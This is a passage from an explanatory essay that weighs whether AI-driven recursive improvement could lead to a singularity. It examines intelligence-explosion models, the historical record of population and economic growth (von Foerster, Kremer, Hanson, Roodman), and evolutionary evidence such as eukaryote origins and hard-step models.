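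The gains available without retraining can be large. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis of improvements such as prompting, fine-tuning and scaffolding. A single improvement often raised performance in a particular domain by the same amount as a fivefold increase in training computation, and occasionally by the same amount as a hundredfold increase. If a fast loop produced several of these improvements, capability could jump within days.

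That jump would still be limited if the underlying model sets a ceiling. A new model could raise the ceiling and allow more fast gains, but the long-run pace would then depend on the wait for new models. The agent could avoid this wait by changing the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, without a full training run. Eth and Davidson mention modifying parts of existing systems as one possible route. If this produced lasting gains in every area that matters for AI research, the relevant generation time could fall from months to hours or less. Ord's mathematics doesn't rule that out, and his case against it rests on his view that each kind of improvement needs some minimum time.

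### From human speed to machine speed

Vinge expected machines to create still more intelligent ones "on a still-shorter time scale", as Vinge put it in his 1993 essay. Ord expects this too, but only for a while. He divides the bounded path that he finds plausible into four phases, numbered from 0:

- Phase 0: exponential growth at the pace of human research.
- Phase 1: super-exponential growth while rounds get shorter.
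- Phase 2: much faster exponential growth, with the generation time near its minimum.
- Phase 3: levelling off near a ceiling.

In phase 1, the super-exponential phase, the growth rate at first rises faster and faster, then more slowly as rounds approach their minimum length. This phase can account for little of the total growth. In the example with a minimum of one month, it lasts 3.875 years and multiplies A by 32. If the ceiling is a billion times the starting level, most of the remaining growth is exponential and takes about two years. Phase 1 matters mainly because it determines how fast that later growth is.

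Ord's phase 2 depends on each round improving A by a constant proportion, which he finds quite plausible. If each round instead added a constant amount, A would eventually grow linearly. If the proportional gain kept rising, growth would remain super-exponential even with fixed-length rounds. The phases also depend on rounds reaching their minimum length before A nears its ceiling. If training runs shorten as slowly as Davidson's median numbers imply, A could level off while rounds were still getting shorter, and there would be no phase 2.

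## Does human history show growth heading for a singularity?

Human history is the longest available record of growth that feeds on itself. Over the past ten thousand years, the growth rates of the world's population and economy have tended to rise. Several researchers have fitted power laws to this record and found exponents well above 1. Their fitted curves reach a singularity in the 21st century, one of them on 13 November 2026.

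### The doomsday formula

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted this formula to them:

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. The formula differed from the estimates by about 7% on average. It corresponds to a power law with p = 2.01, which is almost exactly the hyperbola from the first table. The date had a margin of error of ±5.5 years. According to HeadTopics' *Weltuntergang 2026*, von Foerster chose the exact day because it was his birthday.

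Models of animal populations usually assume that crowding slows growth. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that it could speed growth in a species that communicates. Most animals compete for food, but people can form coalitions, until the whole population is in effect a single player in a game against nature. A larger coalition plays better, so the growth rate rises with population size.

| Middle of the year | Population in the formula | Growth per year | Time to double |
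|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 1.5% | 33 years |
| 1993 | 5.6 billion | 3.0% | 17 years |
| 2000 | 7.0 billion | 3.8% | 13 years |
| 2010 | 11 billion | 6.0% | 8 years |
| 2020 | 29 billion | 16% | 3 years |
| 2025 | 131 billion | 72% | 8 months |

One day before the singularity, the formula gives a population of about 60 trillion, with roughly two square metres of land per person. The paper predicted that our great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve.

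It is unclear how seriously von Foerster meant this. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, considers the date tongue-in-cheek. The historian Alan MacEachern went through von Foerster's papers for *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* and found that von Foerster wrote a withering rebuttal to a letter about the article, then had to revise it in a hurry when he learned that the letter was a joke. Von Foerster's article does make a practical proposal, which is to halve the birth rate.

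### When and why the trend broke

About 8.3 billion people were alive on 13 November 2026, according to HeadTopics. The formula had reached that number in 2004.

The growth rate departed from the formula long before the population did. UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026) quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen as saying that population growth peaked in the early 1960s, just after the paper appeared. But the population fell behind the formula only from about 1993, and in the 1970s and 1980s the formula had done better than most demographers' forecasts. Anyone who checked only the population size would therefore have thought for three decades that the hyperbola still held. Dividing 1 by the growth rate, as in the earlier test, would have shown the departure much sooner, because under the formula the result should have kept falling by about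 one year every year.

The trend broke because people had fewer children. Births per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s, according to United Nations figures cited in Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). This fall was part of the demographic transition, the change from high to low death and birth rates. As child deaths fell, families had fewer children, and contraception and city life reinforced the change. The economist Oded Galor emphasises another cause: better technology made education more valuable, so parents invested more in each child and had fewer. The United Nations now expects world population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084, according to Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026).

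Critics in the 1960s had rightly pointed to a different limit, that a population cannot double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy. But the formula's doubling time did not fall below nine months until the spring of 2025, when its predicted population was about 120 billion. The limit they foresaw would therefore have stopped the hyperbola only in its last year and a half. The actual cause of the slowdown took effect some sixty years earlier and came from the same technological progress that had driven the growth.

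### More people, more ideas

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a more specific mechanism than coalitions. More people have more ideas, and each good idea is worth more in a larger population because everyone can use it at the same time. Better ideas produce more food, which supports more people, who have more ideas. The step from food to people relies on Thomas Malthus's observation that, in a poor society, population grows until income per person falls back to near subsistence.

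A simplified version shows how this leads to a singularity. Let A be the level of technology and P the number of people, and suppose output is A × √P. The square root is there because the amount of land is fixed, so four times as many farmers grow only twice as much food. Income per person is then A/√P. If income stays at subsistence, P is proportional to A². If each person also has the same number of ideas per year, and each idea improves technology by the same percentage, the growth rate of technology is proportional to P. The growth rate of population is then also proportional to P, so p = 2.

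Ideas may get harder to find. If each new idea adds a fixed amount to A, its percentage contribution shrinks as technology improves. The growth rate of A is then proportional to P/A, and therefore to √P. The exponent for population falls to 1.5, which still produces a singularity.

Under that same assumption about ideas, what happens without the singularity depends on what population does:

- If population grows at a fixed rate for other reasons, technology eventually grows exponentially at that same rate.
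- If population stays constant, technology grows linearly.

Even when ideas are equally hard to find, output can head toward a singularity, grow exponentially or grow linearly, depending only on whether extra output leads to extra people.

Whether a model produces a singularity also depends on the form of its equations. Roodman explains that Kremer adapted his model from one by Ronald Lee, which also combined population, technology and fixed resources. In Lee's version, growth rates depend on the logarithms of population and technology, so growth is double exponential, without a singularity.

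Kremer tested his model on population estimates going back a million years. For data up to 1960, he found that the growth rate rose as population to the power of 1.22, which means p = 2.22. Another of his regressions gave p = 2.03, very close to von Foerster's result.

He also used a natural experiment. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas cut several populations off from each other. If more people produce more ideas, the larger populations should have progressed faster. By about 1500, the connected landmass of Europe, Asia and Africa had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, then mainland Australia, then Tasmania. On tiny Flinders Island, off Tasmania, the population had died out.

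This comparison is useful because it doesn't depend on fitting a curve to world population. But there are only five regions, and they also differed in climate and in their native plants and animals. The ranking supports the claim that larger populations have more ideas, though we can't infer the exponent from it. Roodman considered fitting his model to separate regions but decided that the data were inadequate. The estimates for the Americas are too few and too uncertain, and Eurasia dominates the world total, so leaving out the other regions changes little.

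### Hanson's growth modes

Historians more often describe long periods of similar growth, separated by revolutions, than the smooth acceleration of a hyperbola. Hanson (1998) modeled this pattern in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* by fitting a combination of three exponentials, which he called hunting, farming and industry, to estimates of world output over two million years.

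| Growth mode | Output doubles every | Dominant from |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BCE |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |
| Next mode, if there is one | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | within about a century |

In this model, each new mode starts as a small, fast-growing part of the economy and has little effect on total growth until it becomes large. Farming replaced hunting quite abruptly because the two competed for land and labour. Industry and farming helped each other, so the transition to industry was much more gradual.

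Hanson assumes that the shift from industry to the next mode would speed up growth by about as much as earlier shifts did. Growth sped up about 250-fold from hunting to farming and 140-fold from farming to industry. He takes a third factor, about 150, from the change between the growth of animal brains and the growth of the human population. Dividing the 6.3-year doubling time by each of these factors gives the range in the table. In the final version of the paper, Hanson describes a doubling time measured in days and says that the data "weakly" suggest it.

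"Weakly" is appropriate, because the forecast rests on two economic transitions and one that is not economic. Its timing is even less certain. If industry lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming did, the next mode should have begun in 1976 or 1996. The 6.3-year doubling time is also an extrapolation, since Hanson put the doubling time of world output at about 15 years when he wrote. His equation implies a doubling in about 13 years for the first two decades of this century, but in Roodman's data it took 19.

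Hanson's curve fits the past better than a hyperbola, with an average error of 1.7% against 10%. His best-fitting hyperbola reaches infinity in 2004. But his curve has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has only three, so some of this improvement was to be expected.

The growth modes don't rule out a singularity either. If every mode lasted nine doublings and each was 150 times faster than the last, the mode that doubles every two weeks would last 18 weeks. The one after it would last less than a day, and infinitely many modes would fit into the next few minutes. Generation times that shrink like this satisfy Ord's Zeno condition. Hanson considers an infinite series of modes quite unreasonable to expect, and asks only whether an economy that has changed modes several times might do so once more.

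### Roodman's random shocks

A plague or a lucky invention affects all later growth, but most attempts to fit a hyperbola treat history as a smooth curve plus some measurement error. Roodman, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, built these lasting effects into his model. In it, the growth rate of world output at each moment depends on a power of the current level of output, a constant such as depreciation, and a random shock. The shocks accumulate, so the model produces many possible histories rather than a single curve.

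His preferred estimate uses data from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The growth rate rises as the 0.55th power of output, with a standard error of 0.05, so p is about 1.55. Most recorded output levels fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's simulated histories, which start in 10,000 BCE. In simulations that start from 2019 output, output becomes infinite by 2047 in half of the runs, and the probability that it never does is about 1 in 10^69.

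That tiny number holds only if the model is right, and other choices of data give quite different results. When Roodman started a million years ago and used annual data after 1950, the median date moved to 2060. With population instead of output, it was 2175. The results were worst for income per person, where the typical simulation became infinite before 6600 BCE.

The model also fits recent history poorly. Growth during the industrial revolution was higher than the model predicts. Since 1960, growth has not accelerated as predicted, so when the model forecasts each level of output from the previous recorded level, the actual figures fall at lower and lower percentiles of the forecast range.

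Under the power-law formula from earlier, leaving the shocks aside, a singularity 28 years after 2019 with p = 1.55 requires output to be growing by about 6.5% a year already. Output actually doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is about 3.7% a year. If growth followed the same exponent from that lower rate, the singularity would move to the late 2060s. The model puts it two decades earlier because it predicts growth from the current level of output, not from recent growth. It therefore treats the slow decades as a run of bad luck and predicts an immediate return to the old pace.

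Roodman doesn't believe in infinite output. He notes that the equations assume investment pays off continuously and without delay, which may be harmless when growth is 1% a year "but perhaps not at 1% per hour". He concludes more generally that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest.

His theoretical argument for this is that standard growth models produce steady growth because the modeller assumes that some input, usually technology or population, grows at a constant rate for reasons outside the model. If every input depends on output, the economy almost always explodes or decays instead of growing steadily. In one of his simulations, the economy explodes around 1800 if technology and capital start at 0.03117, and collapses if they start at 0.03107.

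The United States therefore puzzles Roodman. Its income per person has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, although its population growth fell from 2.9% to 0.7%. He can't find an equally natural theory for why income growth stayed so constant, so he is reluctant to assume that it will remain so. But a steady trend can be good evidence that it will continue, even when nobody has explained it.

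### How much can the ancient data tell us?

Nobody counted the world's population in 5000 BCE. Researchers who estimate historical populations have largely copied and adjusted each other's figures, so their agreement is little evidence that the figures are accurate. Roodman uses uncertainty ranges of ±25% for 1700, ±75% for the year 1 and ±100% for 10,000 BCE. Most of his figures for income per person before 1500 are interpolations that assume income rose with population.

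The researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that such data cannot establish hyperbolic growth. He ran a regression on population estimates up to 1700 and found that the growth rate was proportional to population raised to a power between −0.2 and 0.5. That range includes zero, which would mean exponential growth, so the data before the industrial revolution do not clearly show the growth rate rising. They don't rule it out either, and the top of the range is about what Roodman found for population.

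Garfinkel also thought that foraging, farming and industrial economies differ too much for one equation to describe them all. Foragers could not accumulate much capital. Farming societies depended on plants and muscles for energy, and did almost no organised research. He considered Hanson's exponentials the neatest alternative to a hyperbola, but thought growth within each era was more likely irregular, with a rough upper limit that rose from one era to the next.

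Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that growth must have sped up before 1700. If the economy grew fivefold between the years 0 and 1700, the same growth rate over the previous ten thousand years would have multiplied it by about 13,000. Nobody thinks it grew nearly that much. But Christiano acknowledged that this argument depends heavily on the estimate for the year 0. If the economy only doubled between the years 0 and 1500, the same calculation gives a hundredfold increase, which is far more plausible.

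Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested the wrong claim. Garfinkel asked whether the growth rate was proportional to output, which means p = 2, but any p above 1 leads to a singularity. Roodman also objected that judging which curve fits better is hard without specifying how random shocks enter the model. Still, he was open to the idea that growth accelerates in episodes, and he conceded that with data this bad, sophisticated statistics may be no more informative than verbal debate.

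Errors in the ancient data affect Roodman's result less than one might expect. When he shifted all his figures down or up by their full uncertainty, the median date changed only to 2050 or 2043. But this moves all the ancient figures in the same direction, so it is a weak test of errors that change the shape of the curve. When he used another economist's reconstruction of ancient output and stopped the data in 2000, the median date was 2022.

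The choice of period has a larger effect. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* extrapolates growth from different eras and gets different dates for a singularity. Growth in the first five centuries CE gives a date between 1700 and 2000, growth in the next five gives one around 2100, and growth from 1300 to 1950 gives one in the late 20th century. Yakovenko, in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, finds that population growth was exponential at first and became hyperbolic only around 1700, heading for a singularity in 2030.

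Growth certainly accelerated over ten thousand years, so a single exponential does not fit the whole period. It is still unclear whether the acceleration was smooth or came in a few jumps. The case for smooth acceleration depends heavily on the last few centuries, which contain only one industrial revolution.

### Could AI restore the feedback?

The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *1960* (2019) that growth was heading for a singularity until birth rates fell. In his account, growth accelerated as long as more output led to more people and more people led to more ideas, but then extra wealth stopped producing extra researchers. AI could restore this feedback by turning money into researchers directly. On the SSC Podcast (2019), Alexander calls the argument very speculative and credits most of the good ideas to Christiano.

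The timing fits the argument that slower population growth slowed economic growth. World population growth peaked in the early 1960s, and output has fallen behind Roodman's predictions since 1960. But this is a single change in trend, and many other things changed in those decades. The steady growth of American incomes is also hard to reconcile with the argument, because US population growth had been slowing since the 19th century. A possible answer is that Americans also use ideas from abroad, and world population growth was still speeding up until the 1960s.

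The simple model of people and ideas can also describe AI workers, with the cost of running one in place of subsistence. If companies keep adding AI workers until the output per worker only just covers that cost, the number of workers grows in proportion to A², as population once did. If AI workers also produce ideas as people did, the equations are the same and the model again predicts a singularity. It could also arrive much faster, because copying a trained AI system takes far less time than raising a child.

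AI progress could accelerate without limit only under several conditions that the historical record cannot establish. One is that AI workers can do everything that people contributed to the feedback loop in past growth. If research still needs people for some tasks, a shortage of people may slow the research as a whole.

The running cost of each AI worker must also stay roughly constant as the number of workers grows. In the Malthusian loop, the billionth person needed about as much food as the first. But more AI workers need more chips and electricity, which may become more expensive. Suppose each idea adds a fixed amount to technology, as in the harder case above. If doubling the number of AI workers raises the cost of each by 41%, the number of workers grows only in proportion to A, and the model gives ordinary exponential growth. If doubling the number doubles the cost of each, growth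 is slower than exponential. But if better technology makes each AI worker cheaper to run, the feedback is stronger than it was for people.

For growth to explode, ideas must not become too much harder to find. Roodman estimates from American data that each doubling of the level of technology makes a unit of research spending about eight times less productive. In his model's example economy, where population, capital and education all grow with output, each doubling would have to make it about 500 times less productive to prevent an explosion. But he chose the example's parameters for illustration, and his equations allow plentiful inputs to make up for scarce ones without limit. We also can't infer from the history of the whole economy how quickly ideas run out in AI research.

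Finally, someone must keep spending the extra output on AI workers. In a poor farming society, extra output produced more workers almost automatically, because families with more food raised more children. Rich families stopped doing this, though they could have afforded many more children, and population data up to 1960 gave no sign that they would. Companies and governments could also decide to spend the gains from AI on something else, or voters could make them.

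## What do eukaryotes and other slow transitions in evolution show?

Evolution has been accumulating improvements for nearly four billion years, far longer than any economy, and people have drawn opposite conclusions about AI from it. On some lists of evolutionary breakthroughs, the gaps between breakthroughs get shorter, and AI comes next. But microbes evolved for well over a billion years before one line became eukaryotes, the group that includes all animals and plants.

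### How two microbes became one cell

Eukaryotes are organisms whose cells keep their DNA in a nucleus, a compartment with its own membrane. They include animals, plants, fungi and many single-celled organisms, such as amoebas. All other organisms are prokaryotes, whose cells have no nucleus and are usually much smaller. Prokaryotes form two groups, bacteria and archaea.

Most biologists think the eukaryotic cell began as a partnership between an archaeon and a bacterium. The bacterium came to live inside the archaeon, and its descendants became mitochondria, the parts of the cell that use oxygen to release energy from food. Many of the bacterium's genes moved into the host's DNA, and eventually neither partner could reproduce alone. Every animal, land plant and mushroom descends from this partnership. Bacteria and archaea have never produced anything comparable on their own.

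According to one theory, the mitochondrion came first and supplied the energy for everything else that makes eukaryotic cells complex. Kay, Spang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dated gene duplications elucidate the evolutionary assembly of eukaryotes* by dating accidental copies of genes. After a cell copies a gene, the two versions slowly accumulate different mutations. If eukaryotes inherited both versions from their last common ancestor, the copying happened before that ancestor lived, and the differences between the versions indicate how long before. Kay and colleagues used fossils to convert these differences into years, and allowed for mutation rates that vary over time.

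Researchers dated duplications in 135 gene families. The archaeal host's internal skeleton was becoming more elaborate by about 2.8 billion years ago, and internal membranes and parts of the nuclear machinery also came early. 85% of the duplicated genes from the archaeal side were older than the mitochondrion. The bacterium that became the mitochondrion therefore joined a host that was already fairly complex, though perhaps not as large or complex as a modern eukaryotic cell.

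| Event | Billions of years ago | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest possible traces of life | 3.7 | Isotopes in rock |
| Host's lineage splits from its closest known archaeal relatives | 3.05–2.79 | Gene differences |
| Oxygen becomes a lasting part of the atmosphere | 2.4–2.2 | Chemistry of rocks |
| Bacterium becomes the mitochondrion | about 2.2 | Gene duplications |
| Last common ancestor of living eukaryotes | 1.80–1.67 | Gene differences |
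| Oldest widely accepted eukaryotic fossils | about 1.78 | Fossils |
| Large animals | about 0.6 | Fossils |
| *Homo sapiens* | 0.0003 | Fossils |

Researchers disagree about these dates much more than the narrow ranges in the table suggest. Earlier studies put the last common ancestor between 2.39 and 0.95 billion years ago. The estimated date of the first split also depends on which archaea biologists have found so far, and finding a closer relative of the host would make it more recent. *Reconstructing the last common ancestor of all eukaryotes* argues that researchers can't give a rigorous account of eukaryotic origins until they know which genes the last common ancestor had.

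If the new dates are roughly right, the host's lineage took about 1.1 billion years to get from the first split to the last common ancestor, which doesn't look like a long standstill followed by one lucky merger. At least for eukaryotes, the intermediates seem to have existed for a very long time without leaving any living descendants. *The Biological Big Bang model for the major transitions in evolution* (Koonin, 2007) had instead described major new forms of life as appearing suddenly, with no detectable intermediates.

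Complex life was also slow to follow. The main groups of living eukaryotes split from each other within about 300 million years of their last common ancestor, but large animals did not appear until roughly 800 million years later.

### Do breakthroughs come faster and faster?

The case for acceleration usually starts with a list of milestones. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) describes one running from eukaryotes through vertebrates, amphibians, mammals, primates and hominids to *Homo sapiens*. The gaps between milestones on such a list shrink from more than a billion years to millions of years. Kurzweil plotted 15 of these lists, some of which continue through writing and computers, and found the same trend in all of them. The physicist Alexander Panov and the historian Andrey Korotayev fitted hyperbolas to similar lists and found that the curves reach singularities in the early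 21st century.

*Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) likewise treats a technological singularity as a continuation of an acceleration that began with life, though it calls endless acceleration an idealization. *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* (2007) draws the more extreme implication that innovation would become infinitely fast "for all practical purposes" within half a century. Its own forecast is more cautious, predicting that people and their technology will form a higher level of organization, as single cells did when they formed multicellular organisms.

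The physicist Theodore Modis, whose compilation of milestones Kurzweil had used, objected that people who choose milestones favour the recent past. This bias can produce a hyperbola without any real acceleration. If a compiler chose one event from a billion years ago, one from 100 million years ago, one from 10 million, and so on, each gap would be a tenth as long as the one before. If the list continued forever, the gaps would shrink towards zero at the present day, which would look like a singularity. A compiler who followed the same rule in the year 1000 would have found a singularity in that year.

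Older milestones do almost nothing to correct this bias, because moving the singularity by a thousand years changes its distance from an event 100 million years ago by only 0.001%. The predicted date therefore depends almost entirely on the most recent milestones, where the bias is worst. Kurzweil's 15 lists are a weak defence, because everyone who compiled them lived at about the same time and could share the same bias.

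Another problem with the biological entries is that they trace the ancestry of one species, so each group on the list lies inside the previous one and is therefore younger. A similar list for honeybees, from eukaryotes through animals, insects and bees, would also crowd towards the present, but nobody would infer from it that bees are approaching a singularity.

### Counting major transitions instead

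A better list would use a criterion that does not mention humans or recent events. In 1995 the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry proposed one. In a major evolutionary transition, things that could once replicate independently become parts of a larger unit and can then replicate only as parts of it. The origin of eukaryotes is a clear example. Their full list had eight entries:

1. Replicating molecules came to live together in compartments.
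2. Separate genes joined into chromosomes.
3. DNA and proteins took over from RNA, which had done both their jobs.
4. Prokaryotes gave rise to eukaryotes.
5. Sexual populations arose from asexual clones.
6. Single cells formed animals, plants and fungi.
7. Solitary animals formed colonies with sterile castes, as ants do.
8. Primate societies became human societies with language.

The intervals between these transitions got longer before they got shorter. The first three happened before or around the origin of the first prokaryotes. If the 3.7-billion-year-old traces are signs of life, all three happened within 200 to 800 million years of Earth becoming habitable. The fourth took about another 1.5 billion years, even if we count it as complete once the host had a mitochondrion.

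Biologists have since removed language from stricter versions of the list, because people who speak can still reproduce without becoming parts of a larger organism. So whether transitions have sped up recently depends on whether human culture counts as one.

In Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, a book chapter, the AI researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas counts farming, cities and industrialization as evolutionary transitions, with AI as the latest. He compares the industrial revolution with the origin of eukaryotes: people joined with heat engines and gained a huge new supply of energy, as the early eukaryotic cell did with mitochondria. He argues that transitions have been coming faster, and denies that this is only an artefact of how little we know about the distant past. In his account, each transition produces something better at learning, including learning how to learn, so the next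 transition comes sooner.

This is a reasonable explanation for why culture changes faster than genes, but it fits the older record badly, because eukaryotes were slow to appear despite whatever learning ability the first cells gained. The newer entries also stretch the definition of a transition. Agüera y Arcas says city dwellers could no more survive alone than a cell of the human body could, but a person who leaves the city can still have children, while a mitochondrion outside its cell cannot reproduce. Computers never replicated independently before they joined up with people. He thinks transitions are speeding up, but he expects AI performance to keep growing exponentially for some time, and exponential growth would not produce a singularity.

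Szathmáry has co-written a paper on "evolvable AI", meaning AI systems that can undergo evolution. The paper argues that some trends in AI resemble those in major transitions, such as the way teams of AI agents blur what counts as a single system. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) reviews the paper favourably but points out that similar things happen on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution. According to the review, AI is not yet a major transition, but a lasting symbiosis between humans and machines would definitely be one.

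### Waiting for improbable steps

A long wait for eukaryotes is easy to explain if their origin was extremely unlikely. The physicist Brandon Carter developed this idea in 1983, starting from the coincidence that humans appeared when Earth was about 4.6 billion years old, roughly half the Sun's main lifetime of about 10 billion years. Nothing obvious connects the pace of evolution to the burning of stars, so the two times could have differed by a factor of a thousand.

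Carter argued that if intelligent life usually evolved quickly, we should expect to find ourselves on a much younger planet. He concluded that intelligent life usually takes far longer to evolve than a planet stays habitable, so it appears on very few planets and tends to appear late on those.

In the hard-step model that grew out of this argument, evolution must complete n improbable steps in a fixed order within a window of length T. Once a step becomes possible, its chance of happening is the same every year, and so small that the expected wait is longer than T. Among planets that complete all n steps in time, the dates of the steps are distributed roughly like n points scattered uniformly at random over the window. The points divide the window into n + 1 pieces, so the average gap is T/(n+1).

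For example, suppose a planet is habitable for 5.6 billion years and needs two steps, with expected waits of 100 billion and 1,000 billion years. Only about one planet in 6,500 completes both. On those planets, the first step happens on average 1.9 billion years after the planet becomes habitable, and the second 3.7 billion years after it becomes habitable. The average waits for the two steps are almost equal, although one step is ten times harder than the other. They would be the same if the order of the steps were reversed.

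The model is therefore a counterexample to the idea that progress must accelerate because each advance builds on earlier ones. The first step makes the second possible but doesn't speed it up. The expected time to the next step is the same whether a lineage has already gone one day or two billion years without it.

If n hard steps all happen within a window of length T, the last should happen on average at nT/(n+1), so its date can be used to estimate n. If the window is the Sun's main phase of 10 billion years, the date of human origins suggests one hard step. But the brightening Sun will probably make Earth uninhabitable in about a billion years, long before that phase ends. That would shorten the window to about 5.6 billion years and raise the best estimate to four or five steps.

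*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) compiled the most popular candidates for hard steps: the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, eukaryotes, multicellular animals and *Homo sapiens*. Using the least controversial geological evidence, it found an average gap of 0.84 billion years, with the longest gap only two to three times the shortest. These gaps are close to what the model predicts for five steps, and very different from the shrinking gaps on the milestone lists, which describe the same history.

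However, part of this agreement is built in, because *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* (Watson, 2025) uses even spacing as one of its criteria for choosing candidate steps. The gaps are also more even than we should expect, since random points are rarely evenly spaced. Four gaps from the model would differ by less than a factor of three only about one time in ten. The regularity is therefore at best weak evidence for the model, and could equally come from how people choose the steps.

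Watson also changes the model to include the long delays after some steps. He estimates that about half a billion years passed between the first oxygen-producing photosynthesis and an oxygen-rich atmosphere, and more than a billion between the first eukaryotes and the upheavals that preceded large animals. If the delays add up to Δ, the expected date of the last step becomes (nT + Δ)/(n+1). If they total 1.5 billion years, the best estimate falls from four hard steps to two or three. One is the origin of humans, and Watson's most likely candidates for the others are photosynthesis and eukaryotes.

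### Was the planet not ready?

Mills and colleagues propose that there may have been no hard steps. Eukaryotes are thought to have been improbable mainly because they seem to have evolved only once, but similar organisms may have evolved and left no trace. More than a billion years ago, an ancestor of plants and algae turned a photosynthetic bacterium into a permanent part of itself. Biologists long believed that this had happened only once, until they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done something very similar about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had lived and died out two billion years ago, we would not know that they had existed.

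The first success may also prevent later ones. Early eukaryotes could have occupied every niche where a rival might have developed, although some biologists consider this ecologically naive. A new form of life may instead destroy the conditions it came from. Photosynthetic microbes filled the air with oxygen and so ended the chemical environment in which life had begun.

Mills and colleagues explain the dates mainly by oxygen levels. They estimate that eukaryotes needed between 0.001% and 0.4% of today's oxygen level, which the atmosphere permanently reached about 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago. Humans need more than half of today's level, which became reliably available only about 400 million years ago. On this view, humans appeared late because Earth was unsuitable for them for the first 91% of its history.

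This fits the mitochondrion very well, since Kay and colleagues date its origin to around the time oxygen rose, but it fits other parts of the record less well. The archaeal host had already been growing more complex for hundreds of millions of years by then. Animals may have had enough oxygen long before they appeared, though estimates of how much they needed and how much was available vary widely.

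Mills and colleagues do not claim to have shown that there were no hard steps, but telescope observations may eventually settle the question. Oxygen-rich atmospheres should be extremely rare if photosynthesis was a hard step, as Watson thinks, but common on Earth-like planets that are old enough if there were no hard steps.

The two explanations have much the same implication for acceleration. Whether breakthroughs depended on luck or on slow environmental change, improvement within existing forms of life did not necessarily bring them closer. The environmental explanation does include a feedback loop, since life produced the oxygen that later life needed, but that loop may have taken hundreds of millions of years to complete.

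### A threshold in gene length

Further evolution may also have required a new method. Muro, Ballesteros and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of eukaryotes as an evolutionary algorithmic phase transition*, compared the average lengths of genes and proteins in 6,519 species. In prokaryotes, longer genes mean longer proteins, because three letters of DNA specify each building block of a protein. In species whose average gene is longer than about 1,500 letters, average protein length stays at about 500 building blocks. The extra DNA does not code for protein. Some of it separates the coding parts of a gene, which cells can join in different ways to make several proteins from one gene.

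Muro and colleagues interpret the threshold as a search problem. The number of possible proteins grows so fast with length that blind trial and error eventually can't find longer ones that work. On this view, eukaryotes got past this limit by evolving new ways to use and regulate the proteins they already had. The term "algorithmic phase transition" in the paper's title comes from computer science, where some problems get harder to solve as they grow, then easier once a different kind of solution becomes available.

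In the model, average gene length grows exponentially, doubling about every 690 million years. It starts at 554 letters in the last common ancestor of all life, 3.6 billion years ago, and reaches 1,500 about a billion years later. The growth rate does not change at that threshold, but what genes can do changes abruptly. If this is right, a dramatic new capability is not evidence that the underlying process has sped up.

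The threshold in protein length is clear in the data, but the evidence that the search became hard is much weaker. Muro and colleagues measure hardness by dividing the time since the common ancestor of all life by average gene length, and the result peaks near 1,500 letters. Any quantity that grows exponentially produces such a peak when it reaches 2.72 times its starting value, which for a gene length that starts at 554 letters is about 1,500. For a savings account with 5% interest, elapsed time divided by the balance peaks after 20 years, though saving is no harder in that year than in any other.

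The model's date for the threshold, 2.6 billion years ago, is also a weak test of the model. It falls between the host's first split from other archaea and the last common ancestor of eukaryotes, but that interval is more than a billion years long. Muro and colleagues also acknowledge that they reconstruct the whole history from species alive today.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

The long wait for eukaryotes shows that improvement can continue for a very long time without leading to a particular breakthrough. It would be a stronger warning for AI if evolution had been selecting for the traits that define eukaryotes. But natural selection favours whatever reproduces best, and for prokaryotes that was usually not greater complexity. *Primal Eukaryogenesis*, a 2012 paper, disputes the usual view that prokaryotes came first, but accepts that they can outcompete more complex cells at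 producing food from raw materials. AI companies deliberately select for capability, so the success of bacteria over a billion years tells us little about how long those companies would be stuck.

Companies can also choose what to try. Mutations arise regardless of what an organism needs, while a researcher can work out why a design fails and change the part responsible. Open Forum's article describes how an AI system might predict which function it lacks and then find code that provides it. Evolution can do something similar to a limited extent, since bacteria can acquire genes for antibiotic resistance from unrelated bacteria instead of through new mutations.

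Even so, a directed search can take too long to succeed. *Evolution of biological cooperation* treats adaptation as a problem in computer science, which evolution can solve if the time needed grows as a fixed power of the number of genes, but not if it grows exponentially. The same distinction applies to AI research. If researchers had to test every combination of yes-or-no design choices, working a million times faster would let them handle only about 20 more choices. To handle many more, they would need enough insight to rule out most combinations in advance, and it's unclear how far such insight extends.

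AI development could also differ from evolution in its generation times. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* makes shrinking generation times a condition for a singularity, and evolution offers no precedent for this. Even at one generation a week, microbes went through almost 80 billion generations between the first traces of life and the mitochondrion, so very short generations do not guarantee a breakthrough. Later, as organisms became larger, their generations mostly became longer, so any acceleration in the evolution of complex life happened despite this lengthening. Rounds of AI improvement could instead become shorter, at least until they approach their minimum length.

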